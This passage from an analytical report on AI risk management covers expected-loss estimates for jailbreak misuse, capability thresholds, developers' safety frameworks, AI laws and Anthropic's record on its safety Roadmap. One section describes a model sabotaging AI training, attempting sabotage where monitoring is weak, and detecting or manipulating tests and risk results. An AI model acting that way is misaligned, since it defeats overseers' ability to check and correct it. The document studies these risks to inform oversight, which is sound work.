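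If the weights were stolen and every gang could use them, the bypass rate would in effect be 1 and the expected loss would be $100m a year. The developer couldn't recall the stolen copy, whereas it can block a jailbreak. Even a 1% yearly chance of such a theft adds $1m a year to the expected loss, as much as remains after the classifier fix.

### When a guess is ten times out

The formula multiplies four numbers, so a tenfold error in any one of them changes the answer tenfold. The developer can check some of these guesses more easily than others.

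| Guess | Ten times lower | Ten times higher | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 attempts a year | 20: $0.2m | 2,000: $20m | Usage logs, which miss attempts that nobody detects |
| 0.02 chance of bypass | 0.002: $0.2m | 0.2: $20m | Repeated tests by outsiders |
| 0.05 chance that help is decisive | 0.005: $0.2m | 0.5: $20m | Trials of people working with and without the model |
| $10m loss | $1m: $0.2m | $100m: $20m | Records of past attacks |

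If all four guesses were ten times too high, the true figure would be $200 a year, and if all four were ten times too low, it would be $20bn. Independent errors would partly cancel. If each guess had a 90% chance of being within a factor of ten, the total would have about a 90% chance of lying between $20,000 and $200m, assuming, as is usual, that such errors follow a lognormal distribution. That range is too wide to judge whether the model is safe enough to release.

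It may still be enough to justify a cheap fix, as with the logins at site A. At $50,000 a year, the second classifier would pay for itself even if one guess were ten times too high, but not if two were.

### When the model is the source of the harm

Anthropic describes a different danger, in which a model that people rely on heavily inside an AI company sabotages work there, for instance by interfering with the next model's training. The model is then both the possible attacker and part of the system under attack.

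An analyst can estimate a gang's intentions and a classifier's strength separately, at least roughly. When the threat is sabotage by the model itself, the same training shapes both what the model tends to do and how well it can evade the controls. A capable model might also attempt sabotage only where monitoring is weak, so changing the vulnerability would change the threat. Multiplying separate estimates of the two would then produce the same kind of error as at the pumping station, where attacks came mostly when the station was weak.

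Counting attempts doesn't help much either. Two hundred gangs make largely separate decisions, but copies of one model share the same training. If one copy would sabotage its work in a certain situation, thousands of others probably would too.

The evidence is also less trustworthy. A shared password works the same way in a test as in an attack, but a model that can detect a test may behave well only during it. If a developer watches a model do 10,000 tasks and sees no sabotage, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000, but only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is watching. Anthropic says it can't guarantee safety here partly because models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. It also expects that AI may eventually do much of the analysis behind risk assessments, and recommends very high standards of evidence at that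 point because a model could have tampered with the results.

These difficulties help explain why developers often use capability thresholds instead of probabilities. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer should apply stronger mitigations. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Developers can test a model for this ability before release, even though they can't test how many people will try to make such weapons.

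A threshold has another advantage for sabotage, because the developer doesn't need to know whether a model would attempt serious sabotage if it plainly can't carry it out unnoticed. This argument no longer works once the model is capable enough, and that is when the developer most needs to know whether it would try.

### Attempts to put numbers on AI risk

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public attempt at a quantitative model. The team, led by the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, modelled nine kinds of cyber attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. To estimate the chance of success, the team split each attack into steps, such as getting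 into a network and moving around inside it, and assumed that the attacker must succeed at every step.

They first estimated each number for a world without useful AI. Then they asked how it would change if attackers had an AI that could complete a given task in a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. The two benchmarks were Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws.

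Nine cyber security experts made these estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. They first estimated alone, then discussed their answers and estimated again. Doing this for all nine scenarios would have taken too much expert time, so for the other eight the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered in the roles of five specialists. A simulation then drew values repeatedly from the estimated ranges to get a spread of possible yearly losses.

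In seven of the nine scenarios, expected losses were higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. The largest proportional rise was in amateur phishing. That result warrants caution because neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people.

The two apparent falls, in state espionage and in ransomware attacks on large companies, may come partly from the method. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more even ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average. Small errors also compound when a model multiplies many numbers. If ten factors are each 10% too low, their product is 65% too low.

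The team compared human and simulated experts on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The humans estimated a much larger rise in total risk, in some cases more than ten times larger. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

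They also assumed that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, because determined attackers could already get past most safeguards. In the invented example, this assumption would raise the bypass rate to 1 and the expected loss from $2m to $100m. The assumption is a reasonable worst case, but a model that uses it can't show what Amir Sadeghi's second classifier is worth. They note that a factor for access could be added, and that their models leave out improvements in defence.

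An earlier, narrower pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), estimated how much AI would raise a cybercrime group's likelihood of success. Seven experts answered every question, and the estimate was a possible rise of 5–10% with the models of the time.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) summarises different methods that other researchers have tried. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 real incidents, looked for steps that take at least a tenth of an attacker's resources, and measured how much AI reduces the resources those steps need. Wisakanto and colleagues place risks in bands that each span orders of magnitude, which avoids false precision but makes it harder to see the effect of a fix that halves a risk. Righetti and Halstead estimated how much more likely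 a man-made epidemic would become if AI helped more science undergraduates to make a dangerous virus.

### No base rates, or hidden guesses

The main objection to all these models is that the worst AI harms have no base rate, which is how often something has happened in the past. Murray and colleagues accept that data on harm from AI are scarce, and that loss of control over an AI system has no ordinary baseline because it can't happen without AI. A long record without such harm would be weak evidence of safety, as the Nimrod's record was, and most of it would predate capable AI.

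Even for a threat as common as ransomware, estimates rely on a lot of guesswork. To count the relevant gangs, the SaferAI team assumed that three large ransomware operations had 150 affiliates each and five others had 50 each, for a total of 700, and that about a third of those affiliates were groups of the right size. For their scenario, they settled on 10 gangs as the most likely number, with a range from 1 to 40.

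However, a capability threshold depends on the same guesses but leaves them unstated. Suppose the developer in the example decides to strengthen its safeguards once the model's help is decisive in 5% of cases. Its reason for choosing 5% instead of 1% or 20% must depend on how many gangs will try and how much damage they would do. A colleague who expects 2,000 attempts a year could accept the same threshold while believing the risk is ten times as high, and neither side would notice the disagreement. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks often leave the reasons for a threshold implicit, and they recommend tying each threshold to likelihood and severity.

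This reply is logically sound, but it doesn't make the guesses any better. A figure of $2m a year can look more certain than a threshold, and a manager may quote it without the range. The better argument for numbers is that events can prove them wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in losses from AI and recorded losses barely change, the model needs correcting, whereas almost any outcome fits a prediction of "significant" harm.

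Reviewers can also catch mistakes in numbers. Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities before sending them to an expert, and he objected to all three. But they tested only one reviewer, in a field with a fair amount of data, so the result is weak evidence of how well anyone could check an estimate of sabotage.

For now, developers would do best to publish rough ranges next to their thresholds and use the numbers mainly to compare fixes. The numbers are not yet good enough to show that a model's total risk is acceptable.

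### A date or a capability level

Joan Trevett's deadline of 15 January 2027 assumes that the model will stay roughly as capable as it was in October, which may be wrong. According to Murray and colleagues, the best models solved about 20% of Cybench in early 2025 and 55% by October 2025. If a new release in November made the model's help decisive in 15% of cases instead of 5%, the expected loss at the old bypass rate would be $6m a year. Sadeghi could then meet his deadline, but the company would have spent two months at three times the risk it had planned for.

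A milestone tied to capability avoids this. The company could require the second classifier to be working before it releases any model that scores above a set level on a test of hacking ability. A new chemical plant must likewise deal with its hazard recommendations before it starts up. The requirement gives managers a strong reason to finish the classifier, since finishing late would delay the model's release.

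It also gives them a reason to decide that the model hasn't reached the level, so someone with no stake in the release should run the test. Some levels are also hard to define. Anthropic revised its definition of the threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research in April 2026 and again in July, and says that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

A trigger can also come too late if the next jump in ability arrives before the fix is ready. If the classifier takes three months to build, Sadeghi can't wait for the dangerous model before he starts. He needs a lower warning level at which to begin work.

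Anthropic ties its risk analyses to both scheduled dates and specific events. It promises a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model in internal use, it allows itself 30 days from when it determines that the model poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research, so a slow determination delays the deadline.

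Checking too often can make the checks less thorough. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months to six, after finding that the shorter interval pushed teams to run frequent tests instead of more thorough ones. It would still assess a model earlier if "effective compute", a measure of the computing power and efficiency behind the model, had grown fourfold.

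The sensible rule for the register is therefore "by 15 January 2027 or before the release of a more capable model, whichever comes first". The fixed date matters most for harm caused by the model itself, because a model that can manipulate a capability test might never appear to reach the level that triggers the work.

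## What AI frameworks and laws say about owners and dates

The invented developer chose to name Joan Trevett and Amir Sadeghi in its register. Real developers publish frontier safety frameworks that describe how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. Most explain how the company decides whether to release a model but are much vaguer about who owns each risk. Anthropic also publishes safety goals with target dates, though it says they are not binding.

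### What twelve frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish one. Six others, including the French developer Mistral AI, had made the same promise but had not kept it.

The team used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the work. A score of 0% on a criterion means the framework does not mention the subject, 50% means it covers it moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% is the highest possible standard.

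In the third version of the paper, overall scores run from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best of the twelve companies' provisions on each criterion would score 51%, almost triple the median, so an impossible standard can't fully explain the low scores.

Copying the best provisions would help most with governance, where the median score is 20% and those provisions together would score 75%. This is unsurprising, because a company can appoint a risk owner without first solving a scientific problem.

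| Governance question | Highest score | The other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the risks? | Microsoft, 75% | NVIDIA and Anthropic 50%, xAI 25%; six scored 10% or less |
| Is there a dedicated executive risk officer? | Anthropic, 75% | G42 and Cohere 25%; nine scored 0% |
| Is there a management committee for risk? | G42, 90% | Meta 25%; ten scored 0% |
| How does the company decide whether to go ahead with a model? | Six companies, 75% | Nine of the twelve scored at least 50% |
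| Does internal audit check the work? | Microsoft, 50% | Seven scored 0% |
| Does an outsider check the work? | G42, 90% | Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50% |
| Does a board committee oversee risk? | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Anthropic 25%; nine scored 10% or less |

Microsoft came first on ownership because its framework gives designated senior executives the authority to manage risk. Only Anthropic had a dedicated executive risk officer, whom it calls the Responsible Scaling Officer. (G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Cohere got partial credit for similar roles.)

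Developers seem to have thought harder about the decision to release a model than about the work that follows. A release decision may take an afternoon, but someone has to maintain the classifier for as long as people use the model.

Among the published results, the criterion closest to a deadline is how often a developer tests its models, though even a perfect score is more like having a review date than a deadline. Anthropic scored 100%, Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90%, and seven companies scored 10% or less.

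### How far to trust the scores

Stelling and colleagues scored developers' written commitments, and a developer may do more or less than its framework promises. For example, xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document where developers usually report them. The team also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a company could get credit for hiring auditors who lack the expertise to find problems.

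Scoring also involves judgement, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. Two researchers made the first scores, two more reviewed them, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This makes the scores more consistent, but it doesn't show how often two assessors working separately would agree. The team works for SaferAI, which helped G42, the third-placed company, write its framework. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether they scored G42 too generously.

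Small differences in rank mean little. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. AI Lab Watch assessed safety practices more broadly, whereas Stelling and colleagues gave higher scores for firm wording in one document.

Some of the scores are also out of date. The team scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published and updated fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes still lacked clear decision authority and independent audits. The governance gaps in the earlier study therefore probably remain, even where a company's score has changed.

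### Who decides at Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for carrying out the whole policy, including making sure the work has enough resources. Resources matter because an owner without money, like the head of the Texas City refinery, can do little.

The officer and the chief executive approve each Risk Report, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models, and decide on any development or release that depends on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally hear about the decision afterwards. But the board and the Trust must both approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models create much of the risk anyway. The exception is sensible because a company under commercial pressure could use that argument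 to justify almost any release.

The officer therefore oversees the work, approves decisions based on it, interprets the rules and receives complaints that someone has broken them. Stelling and colleagues could not tell from version 2.2 whether the post was meant to make decisions or to challenge them. Version 3.4 still combines the two, though it gives staff at least one other executive to complain to, and a board member if the complaint is about the officer. Anthropic's policy has no equivalent of the pumping station's independent decision on whether an individual fix can be closed.

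About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were good. A Risk Report must also get a separate outside review if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information needed to judge the risk.

In the first case, reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The chief executive and the officer have already approved the report by then, so the review may arrive after the model is in use. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing such reviews before the board and the Trust consider the report.

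The policy also lets Anthropic change a mitigation described in a Risk Report, provided it reports any noteworthy change. The public can therefore find out that a mitigation has changed, but the policy does not specify who must restore it or how soon.

### Who decides at the other developers

The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, oversees the company's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and recommends safeguards. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, management makes the final decisions. Stelling and colleagues quote a provision that lets leadership decide without the group's participation, and another that lets the board reverse a decision.

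The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to stop its leadership from overriding its advisory group. A good reason for the change is that the people who gain most from a release are poorly placed to judge whether it is safe. But someone who controls money and staff has to answer for the outcome, as an airline's accountable executive does, and an advisory group may control neither. A reasonable compromise would be to let leadership overrule the group only in writing, with a copy to the board.

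SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reported that OpenAI was looking for a head of preparedness to lead the strategy and execution of its framework. That person would be responsible for the whole programme, but would still have to assign each fix to someone.

OpenAI's framework ties deadlines for safeguards to a model's capability instead of to calendar dates. If a model reaches the "High" level, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI needs them during development, whether or not it plans a release. These deadlines work like the start-up rule for new chemical plants.

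OpenAI is now replacing that framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the rewrite came after a model called Astra neared a critical threshold for cyber attacks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) added that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened safeguards.

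OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that a developer should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to put this into practice. The proposed deadline would fall well before release, which helps when a model can do harm during training. But the Nimrod's safety case shows that people can finish a document on time without making anything safer.

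Outside audits might catch that. *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes seven principles for such audits that OpenAI published in September. Auditors would check whether evidence supports the company's safety claims, test its safeguards, examine its capability tests and investigate serious incidents. OpenAI would register its claims beforehand, so it could not easily change them after seeing the results. The principles include practical recommendations for fixing weaknesses, but none sets a deadline for acting on them. OpenAI said it was discussing pilot projects with several organisations.

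The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment independently of the executives. The version of the company's framework that Stelling and colleagues scored refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". Under that version, mitigations "may be updated if deemed necessary", but it doesn't specify who decides whether an update is necessary.

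Microsoft's framework is better on ownership. It gives executives authority over risk, but it doesn't specify who must repair a particular safeguard. It also mentions independent internal audit and retesting each relevant model at least every six months. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the auditors would examine the risks themselves or only check that staff had followed procedures.

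Meta's scored framework refers to a leadership team that makes decisions, and it commits the company to stop development if mitigations fail. That commitment applies only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it might not apply if a competitor's model could do the same. The Future of Life Institute recommended that Meta set up audits of its framework.

xAI's framework shows some thought about risk owners but gives few details. It says that the company "may" shut a system down if the risk is serious enough, and that xAI will regularly review its own compliance. By June 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no procedure linking a breach of xAI's thresholds to a decision about release. Naming an owner would not help much until xAI decides what the owner must do when a model crosses a threshold.

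### Dates without commitments

Anthropic's policy requires it to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for improving its mitigations. The 19 October 2026 edition lists five goals with target dates (Anthropic, 2026).

| Goal | Target date | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Policy proposal on evaluators from outside who work within AI companies | 15 December 2026 | Anthropic publishes it |
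| Automated investigation of attacks that misuse its models | 1 January 2027 | Effective investigations with little or no human involvement, at first only for possible cyber attacks on some products |
| "Eyes on everything" inside the company | 1 January 2027 | Central records of all critical AI development work, which AI checks for threats |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Anthropic publishes a proposal or explains why it decided not to |
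| Stronger security throughout the company | 1 July 2027 | A "strong majority" of the improvements on a list |

Outsiders can easily check the two policy goals by seeing whether Anthropic has published something. The other three would reduce risk more directly but are harder to check because the evidence is inside the company. None of the goals has a named owner in the public text. Alignment, the work of making sure that models do not cause harm of their own accord, currently has no dated goal.

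Anthropic may well have assigned owners internally, and it gives the unredacted Roadmap to all full-time employees, the board and the Trust. It has good reason not to disclose which engineer protects the model's weights, but it could publish the job title responsible for each goal without making any individual a target.

Anthropic calls these "public goals" and says they are "not hard commitments". Version 2.2 of the policy sounded much firmer, describing itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he expected the change to upset some people. He also pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, although readers could easily think it had bound itself.

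Anthropic's main argument for the dates is that they act as a "forcing function". Many of the goals require departments to work together, sometimes against the company's immediate commercial interests, and a public date gives them a reason to cooperate. Anthropic says its earlier policy had this effect on the protections it built against misuse for chemical and biological weapons.

Binding commitments can also discourage honesty, because a company has less reason to hide a problem if it risks only embarrassment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, explain that under the old policy Anthropic would have faced very costly safeguards, or even a pause, if it declared that a model had crossed a higher threshold. This gave it an incentive not to make that declaration.

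Another reason is that a company required to promise it will meet all its goals would probably choose easier ones or later dates. If it is 70% confident of meeting each of five independent goals, it has only about a 17% chance of meeting all five.

Critics reply that a promise means little if there is no penalty for breaking it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that Anthropic had almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost" across the industry and urged Anthropic to restore its pledge to pause.

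Williams and Freund object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public version. They suggest that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or spending on the goals. This is a good suggestion, because a company controls its budget even when it can't be sure the research will succeed. They still came to view the new policy more favourably than at first, because they thought admitting constraints was better than keeping a commitment the company would not follow.

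The strength of a commitment should depend on the kind of work. A non-binding date is reasonable for research, such as automating the investigation of attacks, because nobody knows how long it will take. It is much less reasonable for a repair that engineers already know how to make. Sadeghi's second classifier is closer to a repair, so the developer could promise to have it working before the next release. Anthropic's Roadmap treats both kinds of work the same way, although some of the security improvements it lists are probably routine.

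Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves earlier versions of each goal with its target date at the time, so readers can see when a date has moved. Federal agencies must do something similar with their plans of action. Anthropic also says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't meet it. The discussion below covers how well it has kept to its dates.

### What the law adds

Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

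The Act requires a developer to describe how its internal governance will ensure that it carries out its framework, but does not require it to name a person responsible. The developer must review the framework every year, publish and justify any material change within 30 days, and report a critical safety incident within 15 days. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. None of these deadlines requires the developer to fix a weakness. The developer must describe how it uses outside assessors, but the Act does not require an independent audit.

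Because the fines depend on what a developer has promised, the law may also encourage vague promises. A company that promises a second classifier by 15 January could be fined for missing the date, but there is very little risk in promising to "consider additional safeguards as appropriate". The fine is also small compared with the cost of some safeguards. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%, which must cost a company of that size far more than $1 million.

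Anthropic and OpenAI have each written separate documents for regulators. Williams and Freund mention Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to cover the Californian and European rules. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so missing a date on the Roadmap would probably not violate SB 53 by itself, unless the Frontier Compliance Framework included the same promise.

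The European Union says much more about ownership. Its AI Act puts duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can follow the July 2025 Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signing the code is voluntary. In 2025 Meta declined, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

That chapter requires a developer to define responsibilities for severe risks at every level of the company. It separates four jobs: overseeing the work, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the owners, and giving assurance that the measures are adequate. A developer can satisfy this part of the Code by giving ownership to senior executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the Head of Research or the Head of Product. These executives then assign parts of the job to managers below them. The executive who monitors the owners must not also run research or product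 development.

This is close to the arrangement in the invented developer's register. The Code also requires the company to give these people enough money, staff and authority, which helps to ensure that owners have the power to act. But the responsibilities cover kinds of risk and parts of the business, not individual fixes, and the Code calls for job titles instead of people's names.

The Code sets several deadlines for reports and reviews. A developer must assess at least once a year whether it is following its framework, and must make a remediation plan if it finds a risk that it will stop following it. The Code does not require each action in that plan to have an owner and a date. It generally requires independent evaluators to test a model, except in cases such as when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The EU's AI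 Office supervises compliance.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The version the legislature first passed in June 2025 required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance, which is programme-level ownership. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing changes that brought it closer to California's law. The Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, but this too is a deadline for telling the state about a problem, not for fixing it.

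Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, but their value for follow-through will depend on what the auditors examine. If auditors only confirm that a developer has a framework and a list of responsible staff, a company could pass every year with the same jailbreak still working. Retesting weaknesses from the previous audit would prevent this.

The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor and committee would fill two of the gaps that Stelling and colleagues found in most frameworks, but the accord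 is not legally enforceable, so a company that ignored its auditor would face only criticism.

Legislators who want fixes to have owners and dates could borrow the rule in the EU's 2024 regulation for digital providers. A similar rule in an AI law would let a regulator ask Joan Trevett's company for her name, Sadeghi's name and the date of the second classifier, while letting the company keep the technical details confidential.

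## AI developers' record against their own deadlines

Since no AI law yet sets a deadline for a particular fix, developers set their own and usually decide for themselves whether they have met them. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a useful example because the company keeps a dated log of changes and an archive of old goals. The record covers only eight months, from 19 February to 19 October 2026, but Anthropic has closed seven of the twelve goals in that time.

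### Seven goals closed, five open

The table combines Anthropic's update log with its archive of previous goals. Anthropic judged every outcome itself and did not name an owner for any goal in either source.

| Goal | Original target | Changes | Position on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | None | Done by 2 April; two projects started |
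| Internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | None | Done on 29 March; Anthropic later decided against a follow-up goal |
| List the parts, costs and timelines of an extremely secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Moved on 5 May to 30 September | "Broadly achieved" |
| Prototype that verifies which model weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Renamed | Achieved |
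| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | None | Met, in Anthropic's view, as of 8 July |
| Check training and models against Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | One deadline reworded on 10 July | Retired with part of the work undone |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | None | Done on 6 October |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
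| Central, monitored records of AI development | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
| Stronger security throughout the company | 1 July 2027 | Two areas added on 19 October | Open |
| Policy proposal on outside evaluators | 15 December 2026 | New on 19 October | Open |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | New on 19 October | Open |

Anthropic counts six of the seven closed goals as met, or 86%. It clearly met three by their original dates. It logged the start of the security projects one day late and the policy proposals seven days late, though it may have completed these goals slightly earlier. Another goal was 138 days late, and Anthropic dropped the last one. The record is still respectable, but writing a report is much easier than repairing hundreds of faults, as VA had to.

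### The goal that moved

Anthropic postponed the work on the secure research environment ten days before it was due, saying it wanted to use the resources for security throughout the company first. Details in its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) fit this explanation. The company had temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and had reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data. Doing this before an experiment in extreme security seems sensible, since a thief would use the easiest way in.

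The secure environment was supposed to include isolated networks and matching physical security. Anthropic prioritized other work over the physical controls, but the 30 September milestone required only a list of components and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. Anthropic made the list and built prototypes to test how much the controls would slow its work. "Broadly achieved" therefore fairly describes the milestone, but not the whole environment.

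The delay may also have been more serious than its length suggests. The evaluation organisation METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* At that rate, models improve as much in 138 days as they would have in almost nine months at the earlier pace, so the finished security work has to protect a more capable model.

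### The goal met early

Anthropic's best result was on finding jailbreaks, or ways around its safeguards. It pays outsiders to find them through bug bounties, and wanted an internal method that worked at least as well as all the participants together.

It built an automated system and compared it with bounties held between 20 April and 11 September 2026. The comparison covered 24 pairs, each combining one of eight questions about biological weapons with one of three generations of classifier. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

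Luck is an unlikely explanation. The three results for each question are probably related, so it is safer to count them as eight results rather than 24. If the system and the humans were equally good, the system would come out ahead on all eight questions only about once in 256 tries.

An outsider would still want to know whether the system had seen the human submissions beforehand and whether it can find as many kinds of jailbreak as hundreds of people can. The original goal also covered chemical weapons, which do not appear in the published result. Anthropic plans to publish more details. The goal was only about finding jailbreaks, so the result does not show how quickly Anthropic blocks them.

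### The goal that Anthropic retired

The alignment goal concerned Claude's Constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how it wants its models to behave. Anthropic promised to keep the public version up to date, check a sample of its training data against the document, and test its arguments that its models are safe. One such test is to train a model to misbehave and see whether the usual assessment detects the misbehavior.

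Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after the target date. It had kept the Constitution public and made the assessments a regular part of its work, but it had tested its safety arguments less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routine checks of the training data because they found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

That is a good reason only if the checks could have found something. Anthropic admitted on 31 August that its detection misses some flawed training environments (simulated tasks on which a model practises), and that human reviewers had dismissed some valid warnings. Anthropic could test the abandoned check by planting known faults in a sample of data and counting how many the check finds.

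In July Anthropic had also changed the deadline for updating the public Constitution, and called the change a clarification. If Anthropic changed the internal version on 1 January and deployed a model trained on it on 1 May, the old wording would require the public version to match by 1 April. The new wording would allow until 30 July, four months later. The new rule is defensible, since a draft that has not shaped any deployed model affects few people.

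### Who checks Anthropic's judgement

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is its co-founder Sam McCandlish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The public therefore knows who is responsible for the whole programme, but not who is responsible for any individual goal.

Outsiders have begun to check Anthropic's Risk Reports, though not its Roadmap. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report for METR, working only from Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

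METR had much more access for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. Outsiders might similarly question whether Anthropic has "broadly achieved" a goal.

The public can't easily settle such questions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He also promised a report "in the coming weeks" on where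 Anthropic stands against its scaling policy.

Outside evaluators' access is improving. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its systems similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. Anthropic could also ask the METR team to grade the Roadmap.

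Such a team might also find safeguards that don't cover everything they should. Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025, but the classifiers did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are easier to trace than members of the public, so the added risk may have been small. Still, the mistake is the same one Colin Marsh would make if he deleted the shared account on the main controller and forgot the panel in the pump hall. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the gap in its August Risk Report.

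### What the changes mean

This record can be read as evidence that the Roadmap is working. Anthropic explained its changes, kept the old dates visible and postponed one project to do more urgent security work. It also made one open goal harder by adding data centre and platform security. A company that never changed a goal in eight months would probably be ignoring what it had learned.

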